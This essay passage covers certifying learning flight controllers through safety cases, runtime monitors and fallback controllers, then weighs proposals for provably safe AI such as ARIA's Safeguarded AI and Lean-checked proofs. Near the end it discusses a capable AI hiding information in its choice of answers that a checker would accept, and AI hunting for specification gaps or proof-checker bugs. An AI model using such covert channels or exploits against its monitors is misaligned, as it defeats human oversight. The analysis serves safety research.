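Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, argued that part of the difficulty came from the rules, which assessed software for correctness rather than directly for safety. Manufacturers analyse the safety of an aircraft system using an informal description of it, then use DO-178B to show that the software matches the description exactly and so introduces no new hazards. A controller that learns can't match a fixed description, but it might still be safe. Rushby proposed analysing directly whether the software preserved safety.

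Rushby also doubted that the existing rules worked entirely for the reasons people supposed. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London. The crew found that some of the fuel tanks were critically low and landed in Amsterdam. Two computers monitored the fuel, and the one that seemed healthier controlled the output. Both had faults, and the one in control could not send any data. Other backups did not take over because the computers had not indicated that both had failed. Rushby suggested that the good record of certified software might owe a lot to cautious engineering and a strong safety culture, which outsourcing and rapid innovation were eroding.

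He therefore favoured a safety case, a document that states what the developers claim about a system, the evidence, and the argument connecting them. Regulators in Britain already used safety cases for air traffic management and defence. If the argument is formal, it has the form

$$A_1, \dots, A_n, S \vdash C$$

which means that if the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ hold, the system $S$ satisfies the claim $C$. Some of the checking can then take place in flight, with a monitor that watches the assumptions. In the one-weight controller, for example, the proof assumed that gusts never exceeded 0.2. If the aircraft measured a gust of 0.3, the proof would no longer apply, and the monitor could trigger a recovery.

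Rushby thought it was better to monitor assumptions than the software's detailed requirements. Those requirements are so local that a system can be in serious trouble without breaking any of them, as happened with the A340. But sensors can't detect every broken assumption. For example, they can measure a gust more easily than they can detect that part of the tail is loose.

A safety case also shifts much of the work from following rules to judging arguments. In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009), Rushby acknowledged that standards worked well in conservative fields, where they could incorporate lessons from earlier systems. He thought they would probably work less well where technology changed faster than people could gain experience with it.

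Wilkinson and colleagues reached a similar position eight years later. They recommended starting with a safety case, deriving limits on what the controller may learn, and using mathematical analysis to cover much of what testing can't. DO-178C helped because its supplements explained how developers could use formal methods and models as evidence. Many of the safeguards Wilkinson and colleagues listed resemble those on NASA's F-15, including limits on the learned values, dead zones, and a gradual change from one controller to the other.

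The researchers thought all this could fit within the existing regulations without major changes. But it required two techniques that did not exist: one to divide the possible learned states into a manageable number of groups, and one to measure how much of the range of states the checks had covered. The researchers had also worked through only one example controller and left part of their comparison with DO-178C unfinished.

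### An untrusted controller with a trusted one behind it

A monitor is useful only if the aircraft can respond when the monitor detects a problem. The usual design has four parts: an untrusted controller that normally flies the aircraft, a monitor, a rule for when to switch, and a simpler fallback controller. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switching rule and the fallback, but not the untrusted controller.

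Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, remove or change any. A small verified program then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list is always sorted correctly, whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

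A flight controller is harder to check this way, because the monitor often can't tell whether a command is the best one or even a correct one. In Sha's Simplex architecture, the monitor checks only whether the aircraft would remain stable after carrying out the command. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command. Otherwise, the monitor accepts the command, even though it comes from an untrusted controller.

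Civil aviation already used designs of this kind. Sha describes an autopilot certified to Level A that takes steering commands from a guidance system certified only to Level C because it is too complex to certify to Level A. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The first is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range where the second can keep it stable. Both designs show regulators accepting a less trusted component because a more trusted one limits the harm it can do. Neither the 777's main controller nor the guidance system learns in flight, though.

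### Switching early enough

The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller while the fallback can still save the aircraft, which may be before anything has visibly gone wrong. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If the monitor checks at fixed intervals, it should switch whenever the untrusted controller could take the aircraft outside $R$ before the next check.

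Suppose an aircraft is descending at $v = 100$ metres a second. The fallback pulls up with an acceleration of $a = 40$ metres per second squared, after a delay of $\tau = 0.5$ seconds. Before the aircraft stops descending, it loses

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 50 + 125 = 175 \text{ metres}$$

The untrusted controller may make the descent steeper between the monitor's checks. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the controller can add 20 metres a second to the rate of descent each second, the aircraft could lose another 10 metres and be descending at 102 metres a second by the next check. The pull-up would take another 181 metres, so the monitor has to switch at about 191 metres. If it checked only once a second, it would have to switch at 350 metres.

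A larger margin is safer but causes more unnecessary interventions, and a monitor that took over at 350 metres would be impractical for an aircraft that often flies low. Designers also need to know how long the whole recovery takes. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing methods of designing backup controllers for setting no deadline for bringing the system back on course.

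This arrangement makes the billion-hour target much more manageable. Suppose the untrusted controller creates a danger once in 1,000 hours. To keep accidents below one in a billion hours, the monitor and fallback can fail in at most one danger in a million. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million simulated dangers without a failure. If each simulation takes a minute, 100 simulators would finish in three weeks. But the calculation depends on the simulated dangers resembling real ones, and on a reliable estimate of how often the untrusted controller creates dangers. A learning controller could make either assumption wrong.

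### The ASTM standard

In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM turned this design into a standard, F3269, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The revised version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual checks, including one that uses machine learning. It requires a component that checks incoming data, so that the monitor does not rely on bad readings. Designers must set a trigger threshold inside the limits of safe operation and account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

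They also have to work out where the protection applies. If $D_{M_j}$ is the set of conditions in which monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{RF_i}$ is the set in which fallback $i$ can keep the aircraft safe, the protected region is

$$D_{RTA} = \left(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\right)$$

For example, if a monitor works between 50 and 3,000 metres and the fallback works between 100 and 5,000, the protection covers 100 to 3,000 metres. The designer has to keep the system from operating outside that range.

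The formula isn't quite enough when there are several monitors and fallbacks, because a monitor might detect a problem without being able to start the right recovery. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, states the condition more carefully, requiring that at every point some monitor can trigger a suitable fallback. It adds that the monitor and fallback need the same level of assurance as the function they protect against would have needed. If a failure of that function would require Level A software, both must meet Level A.

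Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that continues to learn in flight, an example from Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA. A monitor keeps the autopilot within safe limits, and the pilot can take over if the first fallback is not enough. The standard also aims to let developers update the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the certification. In principle, this design allows a system to learn in operation. Like the safeguards on the F-15, it is a more developed version of the Asilomar group's wrapper.

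A published standard is weaker evidence of acceptance than an approved aircraft. ASTM hoped the design would provide a way to approve functions that had been hard to certify, but noted that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions. Vukas's autopilot illustrated the design, and his involvement was not FAA approval.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

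The best-known system of this type is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can take over a fighter aircraft from a pilot who is disoriented or unconscious. DefenceTalk reports that between 1992 and 2004, 34 F-16s flew into the ground while still under control, killing 24 people. ASTM uses this kind of system as a worked example, with the pilot as the untrusted function. A licence is some evidence of a pilot's ability, but it does not cover every way a person can fail.

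Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation and looks up the terrain ahead in a digital map. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system builds a profile of the highest points and constantly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now. If that path would hit the profile, the system takes over and flies the recovery. ASTM's version returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is heading clear of the ground.

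In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. With 95 per cent confidence, that puts its failure rate under similar conditions at no more than about one in 560 recoveries. The tests fall far short of showing a rate of one in a million, but a system that prevents most crashes is well worth having when the alternative is no protection.

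The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is fairly easy when an aircraft is diving at the ground and the pilot is not responding. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin installing it on two more types of aircraft.

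This record is strong evidence that a monitor and a simple fallback can prevent accidents that the main controller would have caused. The evidence is less direct for learning software, because pilots and neural networks usually make different mistakes. For example, a neural network may keep finding new ways to approach the edge of the safe region, while an unconscious pilot does not.

### Where the fallback does not help

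Auto GCAS works partly because the danger it guards against is easy to measure. It needs data on the aircraft's position, its motion and the height of the ground, but not on what the pilot is trying to do. It relies on a map, so it could miss a tower that isn't on the map. Some dangers are much harder to monitor. If a neural network that looks for other aircraft in camera images misses one, a monitor can catch the mistake only if it has another way to detect that aircraft, which engineers would then have to verify.

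The aircraft also needs enough time to recover. In the earlier example, the monitor takes over at 191 metres, but a landing aircraft has to go lower than that. Engineers could use a different rule for landing, with a slower descent and a smaller margin, but close to the runway the aircraft may be too low to recover.

The most serious difficulty for NASA's original purpose is that the fallback has to be safe, and a conventional controller designed for an undamaged aircraft may not be able to fly a damaged one. On the F-15, pilots could still fly with conventional control after the simulated stabilator failures, so switching the network off was reasonable. After worse damage, the learning controller might be the only one that could keep the aircraft in the air, and a monitor that switched it off could cause a crash.

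Rushby considered removing the monitor's limits once the aircraft was damaged, so that the learning controller could do whatever was necessary. This would require a switch to remove the limits when the damage was bad enough. He thought an automatic switch would be impossible to certify, and expected that pilots would never use a manual one. He found Simplex much more attractive for fine-tuning an undamaged aircraft. Conventional aircraft may need as many as 30 sets of gains, and engineers have to certify each one. If a learning controller provided good performance, they could use fewer and cruder sets as the fallback, since these would only have to be safe.

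The design therefore offers a way to certify a learning controller where the aircraft can fly without one, but it does little for the emergency that first made such controllers attractive to NASA.

### The position in 2026

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) were still developing guidance for AI in 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. They were working out how to apply existing safety principles to software that learns from data, rather than replacing current standards. Their work covered the quality of training data, the validation of trained models, human oversight, and monitoring after the software enters service.

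A network with fixed weights doesn't change after engineers check it, and they can now prove some properties of such networks. Tracing the network's behaviour to requirements is still difficult, because its output comes from relationships learned from data, whereas ordinary software has program logic that an engineer can follow from an output back to a requirement. Developers have to show where the learned relationships stop being reliable, for example in rare weather or when a sensor fails.

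Military & Aerospace Electronics predicts that manufacturers will first seek approval for narrow uses that engineers can verify thoroughly. It also describes retraining as a new problem for certification, because a retrained model may behave differently from the one regulators approved. Engineers can test a retrained model before it flies, but they can't test in advance the changes a controller makes to its own weights during flight. The article doesn't say whether either regulator would approve such a controller.

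## Today's proposals for verified AI, set against this record

NASA's engineers wanted to verify controllers for particular craft. Since 2023, researchers have proposed using proofs to control AI systems that are far more capable than those controllers and that nobody can fully explain.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the boldest proposal. They argued that building systems to provably meet human requirements is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The AI would have to supply a proof of safety with each action it recommended, so people would not have to understand the AI itself. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI's progress at proving theorems to make such proofs routine. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described another route, in which software works out what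 algorithm a network has learned and rewrites it as ordinary code, which a proof tool can then check for every input. His example was a network that adds numbers.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a broader family of methods with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states a property the AI must satisfy. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification according to the model. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the model would cover supply, demand and faults, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout.

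The guarantee is only as good as the model. Suppose the proof shows that the chance of harm is at most $\varepsilon$ if the model is sound, and the chance that the model is unsound is $\delta$. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is one in 100, the total is about one in 100, and a stronger proof would hardly change it.

### The British programme

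The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple. The original plan was to show AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, in order to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were to work on such guarantees.

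The plan changed within months. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the speed of AI progress as the reason, and says that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

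ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a schedule of eight-week sprints, so that teams can set more ambitious goals as AI improves. The precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a piloted helicopter. Results on physical systems are more modest. ARIA does not report an AI running a physical system under a proven guarantee. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, modelled those chains mathematically and identified promising uses for AI.

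Proofs about software need much less of a world model, because the code describes most of what the program will do. ARIA did not say that modelling physical systems had proved too hard, so the change of plan is not evidence that it had. But the change leaves the original claim about physical systems mostly untested.

That claim depends on four premises:

1. someone can build an adequate model of the relevant part of the world;
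2. someone can state precisely what counts as harm;
3. a person or a program can find a proof that the AI avoids that harm in the model;
4. the system in use matches the one in the proof.

### An adequate model

The clearest warning about the first premise is Rohrs's adaptive controller, which could become unstable because the designer's model left out a short lag.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, expects the same trouble with most of the AI dangers people worry about, because proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. JPL used a verification tool on the software that landed Perseverance on Mars, but the result covered only faults in the code, not whether the landing would succeed or whether a transistor was defective. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On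 those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the model allows for everything that can actually happen, a proof about the model also holds for the world. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. The proof for the one-weight controller used this kind of model, assuming only limits on the unknown constant and the gusts.

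However, a guarantee based on a wider model restricts the aircraft more. The safety filter in the earlier roll-rate example needed commands as strong as −2.2 to keep the rate below 2. Suppose that is the strongest command the control surfaces can deliver. If the engineers widen the model to include damage that halves the surfaces' effect, the highest limit the filter can guarantee falls to $1.1 - 0.2 = 0.9$. The pilot could no longer fly at a roll rate of 1, even in an undamaged aircraft.

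Wider ranges would not have helped Rohrs's designer either, because the equations left out the lag entirely and someone would have had to think of including it. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argued that physics already has a complete formal description of everyday events and that engineers have precise models built on it. Another commenter replied that engineers make different approximations for each use, rely heavily on measurements, and overbuild to damp effects they can't model. Rohrs's case favours the second view, because the missing lag involved no unknown physics.

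Ammann also proposes a runtime monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a backup controller when they disagree. The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, which is why Rushby had recommended monitoring the assumptions of a proof. A reader commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* overlooked this condition in objecting that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The stronger objection is that some broken assumptions are hard to detect in time.

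In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, software-testing specialist Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part scheme only moves the problem into the world model. This is largely true, but Ammann fairly answers that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and this scheme writes them down where people can inspect them.

### A definition of harm

The incorrect ACAS Xu property shows how the second premise can fail. Katz and colleagues discovered the mistake because the property was too strict, which produced counterexamples to examine. When a specification is too lax, the result is a proof, and nobody has a reason to look again. The researchers who checked the Remote Agent's executive in 1997 used a lax property of this kind, which set no deadline for stopping a task.

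Ammann proposes using AI to search for surprising consequences of a specification, which could help when the specification is too lax, if a person recognises the bad case. Ammann also wants to specify something narrower than harm in general, such as which conditions a system must never enter. This suits a power grid, but it is much less suitable when the harm happens outside the specified system. One commenter on Dickson's essay imagined a program that sends a database server on the internet a series of innocent-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover every other system the program might affect.

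Biology raises the same difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted machines that make DNA to come with safety proofs. Dickson thought predicting whether a new virus was harmful would mean simulating a human body for years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 had covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. Ammann answered that a proof could address a narrower question, whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. That test would be deliberately too strict and would also block some useful gene therapies. It may be feasible one day, though Ammann says it is beyond current capabilities. Dickson points out that DNA can also do harm without being part of a virus, so the test would not cover every danger.

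Ammann largely concedes that conversation is too open for anyone to specify safety formally, so the method is better suited to fields that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, than to chatbots. But Ammann also wants to use it to contain AI that could manipulate people, and a critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Restricting such an AI to narrow technical questions would avoid the problem but make the AI much less useful.

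### A proof that someone can find

Hatfield-Dodds considers it hopeless to reason about the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, so for now he is right about most properties of such models.

The proposals mostly avoid this by checking an AI's output instead of the AI itself. The earlier record is encouraging here, since plan checkers such as VAL succeeded with the same approach. Ammann applies the idea to control with a version of the Simplex design in which the verifier has to check only a step or two ahead.

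A very capable AI might hide information in its choice among the answers that a checker would accept. If 1,024 different plans would all pass, that choice can carry $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which can carry one bit. Most planning problems have many acceptable answers, so engineers would more often have to use Ammann's weaker version, which limits how much information the choice can carry.

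### The system in use

The Remote Agent shows how the fourth premise can fail. After the 1997 study ended, programmers wrote the code that later deadlocked in space.

Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one described in its proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot over the internet could not check. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the system with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. Signatures would have exposed the gap in the Remote Agent's case, because the flight code would not have matched the code in the study. But they can't detect a change in the physical system being controlled. When an F-15's stabilator freezes, the controller's code still matches the proof, but the aircraft no longer behaves as modeled.

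### The falling cost of proof

In 2000 Pecheur judged that proof took too much expert labour for anything but small designs. No other part of the old record has aged as badly. In 2024 Omohundro repeated predictions that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate, and AI has done at least that well.

Much of the new work uses Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, so it does not matter whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib, a standard data-compression library written in C, into Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input.

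In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science, and its model then wrote a Lean proof of each. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the company as saying that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026) took this to mean under $2,000 for each problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success. Even $2,000 per problem is less than a few weeks of an expert's time would cost.

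In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, explains what such code does and does not establish. The first thing to check is whether the statement in Lean is the one in the paper. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

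$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \ge 3$$

Lean counts zero as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement but will never accept a proof of it. The opposite mistake, the lax specification discussed earlier, is more dangerous. If someone added the condition that $c$ is smaller than $a$, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof that has nothing to do with Fermat.

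Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38, or 13 per cent, have code that does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. This is consistent with Lean checking helping to prevent errors, but three papers are too few to measure how much it helps.

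Statements can also be long. The AI company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Nobody has to read the proof, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

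Large proofs are also hard to check in practice. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the post's author could check it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's new skill but warn that rushing to put everything into Lean could do lasting damage.

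AI also turned out to be good at finding faults in proof checkers. After it helped to expose several in the summer of 2026, Lean's developers began supplying extra kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. It checks Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Con-leche's consistency proof still relies on the official kernel, set theory and the compiler, but a false proof now has to get past several independent programs.

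### Whether AI can also do the modelling

If AI had eliminated only the checking time in 1997, the study of the executive would have fallen from about 13 person-weeks to 12, the time spent building the model.

Dickson expects little help with modelling until AI is well beyond human experts, because experts have already put something like millions of hours into the hardest models and are still far from what such proofs would need. Ammann expects AI to draft models, suggest changes and point out gaps much sooner, but does not want to automate the work fully, because a mistaken or hostile AI could build its errors into the model.

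For software, the evidence already favours Ammann. Much of the modelling in 1997 was translation, and AI did a comparable job in the zlib project. AI can also help show that a translation is faithful, which the researchers in 1997 did not attempt. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the new version followed the same algorithm.

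Writing the specification is harder to hand over. A compression library has an unusually simple one, that unpacking a compressed file must return the original:

$$\text{unpack}(\text{pack}(x)) = x \quad \text{for every file } x$$

Even this is too lax, because a program that copies the file unchanged satisfies it and saves no space. Ordinary programs have many more requirements, and few can be stated so neatly. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete website written in Lean. Its developer proved a few properties and relied on existing test suites to define the rest. Ammann accepts in the revised thesis that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Part of ARIA's programme therefore aims to help people write and inspect them. Ammann lists as an open question how far AI can help without people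 having to trust it blindly.

There is much less evidence that AI can produce sound models of the physical world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a model of their surroundings and a simplified version of it for a verifier to analyse, with a measured error between the two. The paper is a research agenda, though it cites early results on parts of the idea. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a learned model safe to rely on.

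Suppose an AI learned a model of the plant in Rohrs's example from data in which the commands oscillated slowly, at 0.1 radians per second. A model without the lag would predict the plant's response with an error of only about 1.3 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for sensor noise. At 16.1 radians per second, the same model would miss the instability. The AI could avoid this by testing the plant at higher frequencies, as a careful engineer would, but only if it knew that those frequencies mattered. On an aircraft, the tests themselves might be dangerous.

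### Where the comparison breaks down

The record consists of a few cases. One program deadlocked once in space, one experiment compared verification tools using one pair of people per method, and two pilots rated how the F-15's network performed with a stabilator frozen. These cases can show that a premise sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail in systems that ARIA or others might build.

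The old systems were also easier to describe. Engineers have equations for how an aircraft flies and can test them in wind tunnels. They have nothing comparable for how a person will use a chatbot's answer, so the record probably makes verification look easier than it is for AI that deals with people. It may make verification look harder than it is for software security, because a verifier can work from a program's exact code but only from an approximate model of an aircraft.

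Differences of scale make some lessons doubtful. The F-15's network had 23 weights, and a language model with 70 billion has about three billion times as many. A person could study the F-15's weights one at a time to work out which had caused an oscillation, but nobody can do that with 70 billion weights.

NASA's researchers also had far less money and computing power. In 1997 each check of the executive used at most 7 megabytes of memory, and the machine that compiled the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had about 70,000 times as much. The Remote Agent project cost $8 million. A method's failure around 2000 for lack of labour or memory is therefore poor evidence that it would fail today. The missing lag and the mistaken collision-avoidance property are better evidence, because more computing power would not have corrected either.

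The largest difference may be that NASA's software had no reason to deceive the people checking it. The Remote Agent did not look for gaps in its specification, and the F-15's network did not search for commands that its limiter would miss. Some proposals for verified AI are meant for systems that might do both. Breitner has not seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, which is reassuring evidence about proof checkers so far. But AI has found such bugs when people were looking for them, and NASA's record does not show what happens when the system being checked looks for them itself.
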